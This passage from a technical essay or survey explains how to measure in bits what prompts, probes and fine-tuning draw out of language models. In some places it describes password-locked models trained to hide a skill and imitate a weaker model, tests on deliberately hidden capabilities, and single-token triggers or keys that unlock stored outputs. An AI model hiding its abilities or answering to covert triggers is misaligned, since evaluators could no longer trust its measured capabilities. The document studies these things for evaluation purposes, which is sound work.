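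In both cases, the total is the bits needed to describe the helper plus the bits that remain once it has helped. A 300-bit prompt that states a method has a lower total than a list of answers once there are enough questions. Pass's prompt value leaves out the bits needed to write the prompt down, so a parrot prompt scores very well.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the comparison directly in *Probing via Prompting* by replacing the probe with a soft prompt. They tuned up to 200 vectors at the start of GPT-2's input until the model itself produced the right tags. The table compares this with an ordinary two-layer probe. Always choosing the most common tag would be correct for 12.58% of the real tags and 6.58% of the random ones.

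| | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | GPT-2 with random weights, real tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% |
| Probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% |

When the model had random weights, the probe still got nearly half of the tags right, so it must have learned a good deal by itself. The soft prompt did barely better than always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues conclude that prompts learn much less on their own than probes do, and that the tags the soft prompt recovered from the trained model were already encoded there.

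The random tags complicate this conclusion. GPT-2 had never learned them, yet with the soft prompt it produced 74% of them correctly, more than the probe did. The prompt's 200 vectors contain at least 150,000 adjustable numbers, enough to hold a lot of information about individual words, and a trained model can apparently use that information well. So a soft prompt that works on a trained model may have drawn on something the model already knew or supplied something new. Neither accuracy nor the test with random weights can distinguish these cases, but the number of training labels the prompt needed might help.

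Probes and prompts differ in other ways too. A probe does some computing of its own. If a model's states contain the numbers 17 and 25, a large enough probe could learn to add them, even if the model couldn't. With an ordinary prompt, all the computing happens inside the model, so if the answer isn't in the prompt and isn't a lucky guess, the model must have produced it. A prompt can also set off a long chain of thinking whose result isn't in the model's initial states, so a probe couldn't read it there.

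Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, studied a model that forecasts time series. From the states in its middle layers, probes could tell low-frequency waves from high-frequency ones with hardly any bits, while random labels took at least as many bits as they would without a probe. The researchers then erased this distinction from the states so that a linear probe could no longer read it. The error in the frequency of the model's output rose from 137.7 to at most 140.8, whereas losing all information about frequency would have raised it to about 145. Erasing the distinction from the output layer alone reduced the error to 134.3. The model was already inaccurate at most frequencies, so there was limited room for it to get worse,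 but erasing information that was very easy to read still made little difference to the output. Measuring what a prompt supplies doesn't leave this gap, because the measurement is made on the output itself.

Finally, a probe needs many labels, but a prompt may serve a single answer. Voita and Titov spread a probe's codelength over almost a million words. With only one label and four options, the online code takes 2 bits whatever the states contain, because there are no earlier labels to learn from. The log-ratio doesn't need many labels, so it can assign a value to one hint for one proof.

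## Bits absorbed in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses labels to change the model, whereas a probe learns from labels and leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a model fails a set of chemistry questions, then passes similar ones after training on some examples. The examples may have supplied the chemistry, or the model may already have had that knowledge and only learned to apply it to these questions. Donoway and colleagues call it teaching when training adds a skill, and elicitation when training brings out a skill the model already has. Test scores can't always separate the two, because a model with a latent skill and a model without it may have the same scores before and after training.

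The amount of information the model had to take from the examples may differ. The online code can measure this because it records how many bits each label takes just before the model trains on it.

### What to subtract

The length of the online code includes both what the model learns and the uncertainty in the labels that no model can remove. If even a perfect model needs 0.1 bits per label, every further thousand labels adds 100 bits, even after the model has nothing left to learn.

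Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, therefore count only the bits above a chosen tolerance ε. Their surplus description length, or SDL, is

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the average number of bits that the i-th label takes, and the sum runs over an endless supply of examples. Labels add nothing once the predictor is within the tolerance, so the sum stays finite.

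The tolerance also sets in advance what counts as having learned the task. Whitney and colleagues tested this on the part-of-speech task from the last section, using states from ELMo. With 461 labeled words, the online code was shortest for layer 0, at about 1,280 bits compared with 1,460 for layer 1. With 474,838 words, the code for layer 1 was much shorter, at 76,000 bits compared with 133,000 for layer 0, so an evaluator who stopped at the small sample would have picked the wrong layer. With a tolerance of about 0.14 bits per word, the small sample gave only lower bounds on SDL, because no probe had reached the tolerance. The full data gave an SDL of about 4,000 bits for layer 1 and 10,200 for layer 2, but only a lower bound of 59,000 bits for layer 0.

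People who fine-tune a model often have too little data to reach a tolerance of this kind, and nobody knows the lowest loss that a large model could reach. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the loss that the model actually did reach. For n training labels, the excess description length is

EDL = online code length − n × final test loss,

where the final test loss is the average code length of a new label under the finished model. The online code length is the sum of the losses during the first pass through the data, which most training programs record anyway. A held-out test set gives an estimate of the other term.

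Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, and a model that guesses needs 1 bit for each. Here are four invented models:

| Bits per label | Online code | 100 × final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, falling to 0.1 after 10 examples | 10 + 9 = 19 bits | 10 bits | 9 bits |
| 1, falling to 0.1 after 80 examples | 80 + 2 = 82 bits | 10 bits | 72 bits |
| 0.1 from the start | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
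| 1 throughout | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |

The first two models perform equally well after fine-tuning, but one absorbed eight times as many bits. The last two both have an EDL of zero, one because it could already do the task and the other because it never learned it. So an EDL means little without the final loss.

This drawback comes with being able to compute EDL on any amount of data. If the slow learner in the second row had only 50 labels, its online code would take 50 bits, its final loss would still be 1 bit per label, and its EDL would be zero. SDL with a tolerance of 0.1 would be reported as "more than 45 bits", which is less precise but also less misleading.

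Donoway and colleagues compare EDL with a version of SDL that subtracts the lowest attainable loss instead of a tolerance. EDL is never larger than this version, and they prove that the difference per label approaches zero as the dataset grows, provided the model approaches the optimum. The total difference can still grow. If the final loss after training on n labels exceeds the optimum by 1/√n bits per label, the two measures differ by √n bits, which is 10 bits for 100 labels and 1,000 bits for a million.

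### A message that carries a model

The sender and receiver of the online code make the subtraction easier to understand. The sender has fine-tuned a model and wants the receiver to have an exact copy. Sending the weights might take billions of bits, but the receiver already has the starting model and the questions, so the sender only needs to send the answers.

For the first model in the table, this message takes 19 bits. Sending 100 new answers with the finished model would take 10 bits, so the other 9 bits come from starting with a model that hadn't learned the task yet.

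Further passes over the same data do not lengthen the message, because the receiver can repeat them without help from the sender. If these passes lower the final loss from 0.3 to 0.1 bits per label, EDL rises by 20 bits for 100 labels. Donoway and colleagues count the increase as information that the model extracts from examples it has already seen.

EDL also doesn't count the information in the questions, so if they included explanations that gave away the labels, EDL would stay small even for a subject the model knew nothing about.

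*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* instead subtracts the bits needed to encode the training labels with the finished model from the length of the online code, as Voita and Titov did for probes. This difference, called the regret, requires no test set, but it also counts memorized labels. If a model memorizes 100 random yes-or-no labels, the online code takes 100 bits and the finished model needs none, so the regret is 100 bits even though the model has learned nothing about new questions. On two standard image datasets, the regret had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. The regret therefore seems to measure roughly how much a model stored, including whatever is useless on new examples, which EDL leaves out.

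### When the result is negative

With random labels there is nothing to learn, so EDL should be zero. Each of 100 yes-or-no labels takes 1 bit to encode when it arrives, and each new label still takes 1 bit after training, so EDL is 100 − 100 = 0. This assumes the model keeps giving both answers even odds. A model that memorizes its training set may also become confident about new questions and get half of them wrong. If its final test loss is 1.5 bits per label, EDL is 100 − 150 = −50 bits.

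Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if the training and test examples come from the same source and no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. The second condition can fail when the learning rate is so high that the model overshoots, or when training continues for too long. A clearly negative EDL is therefore a warning that training made the model worse at the task.

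A single run can also come out negative by chance. Suppose the code length typically varies by 0.5 bits from one label to the next. The sum over 100 labels then varies by about 5 bits. Estimating the final loss from 100 test labels introduces a separate error of about 5 bits, for a combined uncertainty of 7 bits. The 72 bits in the table would be clearly distinguishable from zero, but the 9 bits wouldn't. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the variation between runs, particularly for small datasets, which are the ones on which elicitation is supposed to work.

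### One example, rare inputs and answer formats

A yes-or-no label can supply more than one bit if the model gave that answer a low probability. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the answer is "yes", the label takes 3 bits to encode and eliminates the other seven rules. Assuming the remaining rule settles every later question, the final loss is zero and EDL is 3 bits.

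Donoway and colleagues say in one of their propositions that such a label can contribute at most 1 bit, but their formula for the model's prediction gives 3 bits. The 1-bit limit is correct on average, because in seven cases out of eight the answer would be "no", which takes only 0.19 bits.

Those 3 bits can save many more on later questions. Suppose that on each new question, four of the eight rules give one answer and four give the other. A model that had stopped learning would then need 1 bit per question without the example and none with it, a saving of 1,000 bits over 1,000 questions. The example does this by selecting a rule that the model already had, not by containing 1,000 answers. This is roughly what Donoway and colleagues mean by elicitation.

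Averaging over all inputs can hide what a model learns about rare ones. Suppose 1% of the questions are about chess, and a rule saves 1 bit on each of them. Learning this rule lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits, so an evaluator who computes EDL over all the questions may not notice it. An evaluator who cares mainly about chess should compute EDL on the chess questions alone.

The training and test examples should also come from the same mixture. Suppose all 100 training examples are about chess and the model learns the rule after 10 of them, so the online code takes 10 bits. If the model still has to guess on everything else, its average loss over the full mixture is 0.99 bits, and the formula gives 10 − 99 = −89 bits. The result is negative even though the model has learned chess and forgotten nothing, because the test questions come from a different source than the training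 examples.

Answer formats cause the opposite error. Suppose all 100 training examples begin with "The answer is", and these words take 10 bits in each of the first five examples and none after the model has learned them. The yes-or-no answer that follows takes 1 bit throughout. The online code takes 50 + 100 = 150 bits, the final loss is 1 bit per example, and EDL is 150 − 100 = 50 bits. The model has absorbed 50 bits but is no better at answering the questions. Donoway and colleagues recommend either scoring only the answer itself, which gives an EDL of zero here, or teaching the format beforehand.

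### A task with many parts

Some tasks have many separate parts, like the vocabulary of a language. Donoway and colleagues model this with K concepts that come up equally often. An example costs Δ extra bits if its concept is new to the model and nothing extra if the model has seen it before. They find that after n examples the expected value is

EDL = KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

For 100 concepts and one extra bit each, this gives:

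| Examples | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 100 | 26 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 179 | 53 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 0.10 bits |

At first the examples seem to add very little information. After 10 examples the model has learned roughly 10 concepts, but 90% of new questions are still about concepts it hasn't learned, so the test loss is nearly as high as before. EDL per example rises as coverage improves. It peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept, when the examples cover some 83% of the concepts, and then falls because most further examples repeat concepts the model has already learned.

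They propose this as the signature of teaching. For elicitation, they expect EDL per example to fall from the start, as it does when a single example settles a rule and the rest are redundant. They also expect total EDL to be small compared with the improvement in performance.

### Experiments on existing and new skills

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested these predictions on several model families and sizes. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large share of its best performance. Reaching a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits when the model had to be taught that knowledge.

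Donoway and colleagues summarize companion experiments with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew in the cases they class as elicitation, but rose at first in those they class as teaching.

This pattern alone wouldn't prove much, because someone has to decide which cases are teaching and which are elicitation, and there is usually no independent way to know which skills were already latent in a model. In a controlled test, the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured EDL on the target task. Results on that task shifted from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers changed the prior skill themselves, this is fairly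 strong evidence that prior knowledge lowers EDL.

It is weaker evidence for the reverse, that a low EDL indicates prior knowledge. A skill just taught to a model on purpose may also be easier to reach than one the model picked up in passing during its original training.

In another control, the researchers shuffled the labels among the questions, which kept the answer format and the frequency of each answer the same. EDL fell to nearly zero. If learning the format had accounted for much of the measured EDL, it should have stayed well above zero, so this control also makes the format explanation less likely.

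In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied skills that they knew were present because they had hidden them. They trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Training on a few good demonstrations without the password was often enough to bring the skill back. They didn't report EDL, but their results support the idea that a skill can be completely absent from ordinary outputs and still need very little training to appear.

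*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that fine-tuning on 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the larger model already had part of the ability.

Two details of this result make it harder to express in bits. The smaller models' loss on held-out traces did improve, so they probably would have had a positive EDL even though they didn't reason better, since imitating the style of the traces can lower the loss. The 29 examples may also contain a lot of information. If each trace has 5,000 tokens at half a bit per token, the 29 traces take about 72,500 bits, a thousand times as many as the slow learner's EDL in the first table.

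### The training procedure

EDL also depends on the training procedure. If the learning rate is too low, a model that could have learned a task from 10 examples might need 80, and its EDL would rise from 9 bits to 72 even though the model and the data were the same. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature, because procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. They advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models.

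A fixed procedure may still suit one model better than another, which makes it hard to conclude that a skill was missing. If a procedure reaches a good final loss with an EDL of 9 bits, then 9 absorbed bits were enough. But an EDL of 72 bits doesn't show that 72 were needed, because a better procedure may exist. The search for the shortest prompt has the same limitation, since there may be a shorter prompt that the search didn't find.

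The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning seems to matter even more. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, where it initially scored 76%. With 13 trained parameters, it reached 91% when the training rewarded correct answers, but only 83% when it imitated written solutions. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. The researchers suggest that imitation forces the model to absorb everything about a solution, including irrelevant wording, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

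The size of the improvement is uncertain, because another table in the same paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work, lists 88.2% for the model before training. If that figure is right, training 13 parameters added at most a few points on GSM8K, and some of the 15-point gain may come from the prompt or answer format used in the test.

EDL can't yet measure how much the model learned from the rewards, because Donoway and colleagues define it only for supervised training. A rough calculation is still possible. The run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts per problem in each pass, so the model received 90,000 rewards of at most one bit each. The thirteen trained parameters, at 16 bits each, can hold at most 208 bits, so at least 99.7% of what the rewards could have conveyed is not stored in them.

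### Parameters and bits

The result with 13 parameters is part of a wider line of work. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, also from NeurIPS 2025, measures how much of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one can be recovered by training a small random subset of parameters. If the pretrained model scores 40% and the fine-tuned one 80%, recovering half of the gap means scoring 60%. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered across tasks, model families and sizes.

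There are several ways to convert the 100 trained parameters into an estimate, in bits, of how much information the missing skill required. At 16 bits each, the parameters can store at most 1,600 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. That rate would give 200 bits, but it applies to whole models, not to a handful of adjusted weights. In the companion experiments that Donoway and colleagues describe, restricted training began to fall behind full fine-tuning when EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and more than 1 bit for teaching. At the elicitation rates, 100 parameters would absorb between 1 and 10 bits.

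These thresholds are odd if one thinks of parameters as storage. Elicitation involves fewer bits in total, yet it apparently needs more parameters per bit. A parameter with 16 binary digits surely has room for more than 0.01 bits. Perhaps a few arbitrary weights can't push the model in the right direction, however precisely one sets them. Donoway and colleagues leave the explanation open.

The parameter count also omits everything that the training method supplies. In the experiment with 13 parameters, training makes more than 13 small changes, because the method spreads each number across the whole model along directions computed from the model's weights and fixed random matrices. A receiver with the same model and random seed could reconstruct those directions without receiving any extra bits, so it is reasonable not to count them.

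A low count doesn't prove prior knowledge either. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), a small network with no pretraining learned to recognize handwritten digits when training could adjust only 1,912 numbers, which a fixed random map translated into the network's 6,634 weights. It reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for ordinary training. Although 1,912 is a large share of the network's weights, it is still in the thousands, like the counts that closed 95% of the gap in language models.

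Even a network with random weights has some useful structure. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that such networks reach non-trivial performance when training changes only some of their layers. A better test would therefore train the same few parameters in both the pretrained model and a copy with random weights, as Voita and Titov did with probes. If only the pretrained model learns the task, pretraining must have contributed something.

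### How sharp the boundary is

The formula for a task with many concepts suggests that elicitation and teaching differ by degree. EDL per example always rises before it falls, and it peaks at about 1.79 times as many examples as there are concepts. For a task with five concepts, the peak comes at about nine examples, so an experiment whose smallest dataset has ten will show only the decline, and the researchers may call it elicitation.

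The results are also ambiguous when the model already knows part of the task. Suppose it knows 90 of the 100 concepts. By the same reasoning, the total EDL levels off at 10 bits instead of 100, but the peak stays at 179 examples, because each missing concept still comes up only once in a hundred questions. The small total suggests elicitation, while the rising curve suggests teaching. Both interpretations are partly right, since the model knew most of the task and had to learn the rest.

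Some new skills also take few bits to learn. A model may never have followed the rule "answer 'yes' whenever a question has more than ten words", but it could probably learn it in a few bits because it can already count words and output "yes". I would hesitate to call this a latent skill.

 Whether such a rule was "already there" is partly a matter of words, and EDL doesn't decide it.

Training in stages blurs the line further. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretrained models could often reach strong performance, but only with an added program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. Post-training had greatly reduced the size of the program needed, but there was no obvious point at which the skill appeared. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* also accepts that a few samples can change a model substantially,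 but argues that this doesn't make post-training in general superficial.

The number of bits may be more useful to an evaluator than whether a skill is called latent or new. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can easily bring out a skill that takes 10 bits, whichever label it has.

### Worked examples in a prompt

A model can also learn from training examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The same accounting applies, except that the code length of each label, given the examples before it, replaces the training loss, and the loss on new questions after the whole prompt replaces the final test loss.

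Suppose a prompt contains ten yes-or-no examples, and the model needs 1 bit for each of the first two answers and 0.1 bits for each of the others. The ten answers take 2.8 bits. If new questions also take 0.1 bits each, EDL is 2.8 − (10 × 0.1) = 1.8 bits. By the log-ratio, the prompt is worth 0.9 bits on every new question, or 900 bits over 1,000 questions. The example answers took only 2.8 bits, so most of the information in those 900 bits must have come from the model.

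That argument depends on what the prompt contains besides the answers. If each example includes a 120-bit written solution, the ten solutions take 1,200 bits, more than the 900 that the prompt saves, so the model could have learned a new method from them. The evaluator has to count the bits in the solutions as well, and the bits in the questions if those contain hints.

Prompting requires no learning rate, which removes one arbitrary choice. The order and layout of the examples still matter. Adding a confusing example can raise the loss on new questions, so EDL can be negative here too.

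A model may also have a skill that examples in a prompt don't bring out. *The Elicitation Game* tested elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden skills. Prompting brought out hidden skills on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning worked. Success with a few examples in the prompt is good evidence that the model needed little help, but a small amount of fine-tuning might still work when prompting fails.

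## Defining a capability by compression

If a model needs only a few bits of help to solve a problem, it arguably already had the ability. One can turn this into a definition by saying that a model has a capability only if some prompt with far fewer bits than the solution makes the model produce the solution. A parrot prompt, which contains the solution for the model to repeat, fails this test, while the prompt "use induction" passes if the model then writes a two-page proof.

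As worded, this is only a necessary condition. Treating a short prompt as evidence of ability also requires the converse, that a model has the capability whenever such a prompt exists.

### The closest published definitions

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) probably comes closest to this approach. It defines capability as the set of targets a system can reach within given limits on input and work. Let w(λ) be the least work the system needs to reach a target when given the best possible input of at most λ bits. The target belongs to the set if w(λ) ≤ b, where b is the work budget.

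For the lock with 40 binary digits, a program that tests combinations one by one needs up to w(λ) = 2^(40−λ) tests if the prompt can give the first λ digits. With a budget of 2^20 tests, about a million, the program counts as knowing how to open the lock if it may receive 20 digits, but not if it may receive only 10. Sunehag's evaluator chooses the limits on the prompt and on work separately, whereas the compression definition ties the prompt limit to the length of the solution and sets no limit on work.

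Vergara-Browne and colleagues work with whole tasks instead of single answers. They write C(T_δ) for the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, and C(T_δ|θ) for the shortest such program with access to a model's weights θ. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task if C(T_δ|θ) ≤ b. The information that the model contains about the task is

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ|θ).

If a task needs a billion-bit program without the model and a 4,000-bit program with it, the model contains nearly a billion bits about the task. This measure is close to the compression definition, with the program in place of the prompt. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose b and δ, so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

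The subtraction also shows that the compression definition has to measure the "bits in the solution" with a reference that lacks the skill, such as a weaker model. If the reference needs 3 bits per token, a 300-token proof takes 900 bits. The tested model's own code length after the question wouldn't work, because a model that always writes the same correct proof needs 0 bits for it. No prompt can carry far fewer than 0 bits, so the most capable model would fail. The question belongs in the baseline context, so a model that solves the problem unaided passes with an empty prompt.

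### The argument from bits to ability

The case for treating a short prompt as evidence of a capability has three premises:

- Whatever the prompt did not supply came from the model or from chance.
- Bits measure how much each of them supplied.
- If the model supplied most of the solution, it has the capability.

Suppose the proof takes 900 bits, the prompt takes 60, and the model succeeds in one attempt out of 16, which counts as 4 bits of luck. The other 836 bits came from the model, so the model can prove the theorem. Schwarzschild and colleagues reason similarly when they infer from a short prompt that a model has stored a text. Extending the argument to capabilities is an inference, as are the objections and replies below, except those with a cited source.

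Other contributors may supply part of an answer, such as a search engine that returns the key lemma or a person who picks the best of many drafts. Sunehag describes a common arrangement in which a controller program writes prompts for a model, tests its answers and tries again. These prompts are the system's own work if we draw its boundary around the whole arrangement, but outside help if we draw it around the model. A defender of the compression definition can reply that we should fix a boundary and count everything that crosses it. This works, but the capability then belongs to whatever is inside the boundary, which may be more than the model.

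Computation is harder to measure in bits. Sunehag recounts how OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof took roughly 10,000 agents 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. Kolmogorov complexity ignores search time, so it counts almost none of this effort, even though computation is most of what such a search adds. The best reply is to measure bits with a model that has limited time, so that a proof it can't find quickly takes many bits. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time, which would be about 37 bits for 130 billion tokens.

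The bits of an answer can't always be divided between the prompt and the model. Suppose a model has stored the random bits 0110, the prompt contains the random bits 1010, and the model adds them without carrying to get the answer 1100. Neither string alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it. If we count the prompt first, it supplied nothing and the model supplied all four bits. Counting the model first reverses the result.

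The defender can give up on exact shares and settle for a bound. Suppose someone draws a text from the reference model's distribution, without regard to the tested model. There are only 2ᵏ prompts of k bits, so the chance that the text takes at least B bits and that one of these prompts produces it is at most

2ᵏ⁻ᴮ.

For a 60-bit prompt and a 900-bit proof, the bound is 2⁻⁸⁴⁰. Luck in the search for a prompt can't explain the match, so the tested model must have some special connection to the text. In the example with random digits, k and B are equal, so the bound correctly allows no conclusion.

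The connection may be uninteresting even when the bit count is high. If the reference model writes worse English than the tested model, some of the 840 bits reflect grammar and the usual layout of a proof. Bits also don't measure importance. The key idea may take 60 bits and the routine algebra 840, but a mathematician would hardly give the algebra fourteen times as much credit. Donoway and colleagues similarly caution that EDL measures how much better a model predicts after training, not what the information means.

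A model can supply a large share of an answer without having the ability being tested. The model may have supplied the 840 bits by recalling a textbook proof, in which case it might not be able to produce any other proof. A defender of the definition can fairly reply that recall is also a capability, and that the evaluator should have named the one being tested. But a single solution can't show which capability produced it.

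### Stored texts, triggers and keys

In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiment with famous quotes, two added tokens, "Iron imper", were enough to make Llama 2 give a saying that begins "Imperfection is beauty". The compression definition correctly implies that the model can produce this saying, but this doesn't show that the model can compose good sayings.

A trigger makes the problem clearer. Pass remarks that a single token may raise the probability of a long output by hundreds of bits. For example, someone could train a model to print a stored proof whenever it sees a certain odd token. Nearly all of the proof then came from the model if we measure by the length of the shortest prompt, but from the prompt if we measure by the log-ratio. These results are compatible because the token contains about 16 bits at most, but the proof would not have appeared without it.

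The trigger's effect doesn't have to grow with the length of the stored text. After a few sentences of an ordinary memorized text, the text so far is the best prompt for the rest, and the model can continue with or without the trigger. Relatedly, Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed transformer, a prompt whose length grows more slowly than the answer's can barely change the average code length per token once the answer is long enough.

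The opening sentences don't help when the answer is encrypted. Suppose a model's weights contain an encrypted 10,000-token answer, which would take 30,000 bits to write without the key, and the model can decrypt it with a 128-bit key. The key fits into nine tokens, so the ratio of answer tokens to prompt tokens is above 1,000. Pass mentions short keys and long encrypted messages as a parallel from the theory of time-limited Kolmogorov complexity.

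With unlimited time, the key supplies almost nothing, because one could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and keep the one that gives readable text. At a trillion keys per second, this would take about 10¹⁹ years, so anyone with a realistic time limit needs the key. Whether the model "has" the answer therefore depends on how much the person asking can compute.

The version of Pass's prompt value that accounts for luck gives a more sensible figure than 30,000 bits. If the model guessed keys while thinking, one line of thought in 2¹²⁸ would find the right one, so the key's value is about 128 bits, plus or minus any difference in thinking time. The one-token trigger's value is about 16 bits, provided the token also works when the model writes it itself. In general, a prompt's value under this version can't be much more than the number of bits the model would need to write the prompt itself, plus the logarithm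 of the extra time. Nobody could confirm the key's value by sampling, since that would take about 2¹²⁸ runs.

An evaluator concerned with safety may want to count triggers and keys as capabilities. *Bits That Count* points out that a model with a dangerous skill that nobody has yet prompted correctly poses a very different risk from a model without the skill. Someone can find a 16-bit trigger by trying every token, but a 128-bit key is too long to guess and would have to leak.

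### Counting and running programs

The prompt "count from 1 to 1000" passes easily, and it should, because the model can count. But the size of the ratio means little. If each number and its comma take two tokens, counting to 1,000 takes 2,000 tokens and counting to 10,000 takes 20,000. The prompt barely changes, so the ratio rises about tenfold, although the same simple rule produces both lists.

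The difference I(T_δ; θ) measures how much information a model contains about a task, not whether the model can do it. For counting, the difference is close to zero because a very short program can count without any model. It would also be close to zero for an excellent prover, because a short program can find proofs by blind search.

A prompt can also contain a program that the model only executes. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that there is a single transformer of finite size for which every computable function has a prompt that makes the transformer compute it. A short prompt could contain a program that tries every text until it finds a proof. Under the compression definition, this transformer would then have the capability to prove any theorem with a long enough proof, even though it contributes only the ability to follow a program and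 most of the searches would never finish in practice.

Yu and colleagues note that the theorem concerns a specially constructed transformer, so it doesn't show that ordinary models are universal. They also prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can reach a required accuracy on every possible set of answers if the prompt's length can grow only as a fixed power of the answer's length. Still, any model that follows instructions can run some programs.

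Counting bits leaves out how much work a model does to reach an answer, as an example from Sunehag shows. Each cell in a row contains 0 or 1, and at every step it becomes the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbor, with 1 + 1 = 0. Computing one cell after 1,024 steps by applying the rule step by step takes 524,800 updates. But after two steps the right-hand neighbor has been added twice and cancels out, so the result is the sum of the original cell and the one two places to its right. The same cancellation works for 4, 8 and eventually 1,024 steps, so a single addition gives the answer once one has found the cell 1,024 places to the right. A model that executes the rule and a model that knows the shortcut can receive the same prompt and give the same answer, differing only in the amount of work they do.

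### A decisive hint and a useless one

Yu and colleagues provide data on short hints that contain the main idea. They took 90 AIME problems from 2023 to 2025 and shortened each solution to about a tenth of its length, keeping the core idea and removing key steps. They also tried a prompt with all 90 hints at once. The table gives the number of problems solved:

| Help | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
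|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| None, ten attempts | 13 | 21 | 45 | 76 |
| The problem's own hint, one attempt | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 hints, one attempt | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

If a tenth of the length counts as "far fewer bits", Qwen-14B can solve at least 72 of the problems by the compression definition, although it solves 19 by itself. One of the problems gives three equations relating the logarithms of x, y and z. The hint replaces the logarithms with a, b and c, writes out the three linear equations and names the expression to compute. A model that succeeds with this hint can solve linear equations, but it didn't come up with the idea of turning the problem into them.

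The row with ten attempts helps show how much the hints supplied, because picking the right answer out of ten supplies at most 3.3 bits. Ten attempts raised GPT-OSS-120B's count by 17, and the hints raised it by 25. For Qwen-14B, the increases were 2 and 53. The hints therefore seem to have replaced a short search for the larger model and a search of far more than ten attempts for the smaller one. These are totals, so ten attempts and the hints may have helped with different problems.

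The definition should require a prompt short enough for the model to find an equivalent within the available budget, because a prompt much shorter than the solution can still be too long for that. If a program can check the answers, a model that would write a certain hint with probability 2⁻ᵇ needs about 2ᵇ attempts to produce it. A 5-bit hint such as "use induction" takes about 32 attempts. A ten-word hint of 60 bits takes up to about a billion billion, though fewer if other hints also work. The number of attempts is the same whether the solution is 900 bits long or 9,000.

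Adding text to the prompt can also lower performance. When the prompt contained all 90 hints, including the one needed, every model solved fewer problems than with the needed hint alone. On the problem about logarithms, one model followed a hint for a counting problem and answered 13 instead of 33. Adding a one-line request for a strict step-by-step proof changed none of the totals, with one attempt or with ten.

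### What each measure gives

The table applies four measures to the hard cases. A source named in a cell reports the result or remarks on it. All other entries follow from the definitions and the invented figures above, and no source reports them. "Passes" means the prompt is far shorter than the output.

| Case | Shortest prompt | Log-ratio | Prompt value with thinking | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
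| Memorized quotation | Passes (Schwarzschild and colleagues) | Small if the baseline asks for a quotation, otherwise large | Close to the log-ratio | Doesn't apply to a single text |
| One-token trigger for a stored text | Passes | Can be hundreds of bits (Pass) | Hundreds of bits at the median; about 16 with a charge for luck | Doesn't apply to a single text |
| Short key to an encrypted answer | Passes | About 30,000 bits | About 30,000 bits at the median; about 128 with a charge for luck | Doesn't apply to a single text |
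| "Count from 1 to 1000" | Passes with a very high ratio (Schwarzschild and colleagues) | Zero if the baseline contains the request | Zero if the baseline contains the request | Near zero, with a low final loss |
| Short program that the model executes | Passes if the output is long | Large only if the model can answer at once | Large, minus the charge for running the program | High if training has to teach the program's rule |
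| Ten-word hint with the decisive idea | Passes | Usually positive | Usually positive, and higher if the hint saves thinking | Doesn't apply to a single problem |
| Long prompt that adds nothing | Unaffected, since a shorter prompt works as well | Zero or negative | Slightly negative, because reading takes time | Doesn't score prompts |

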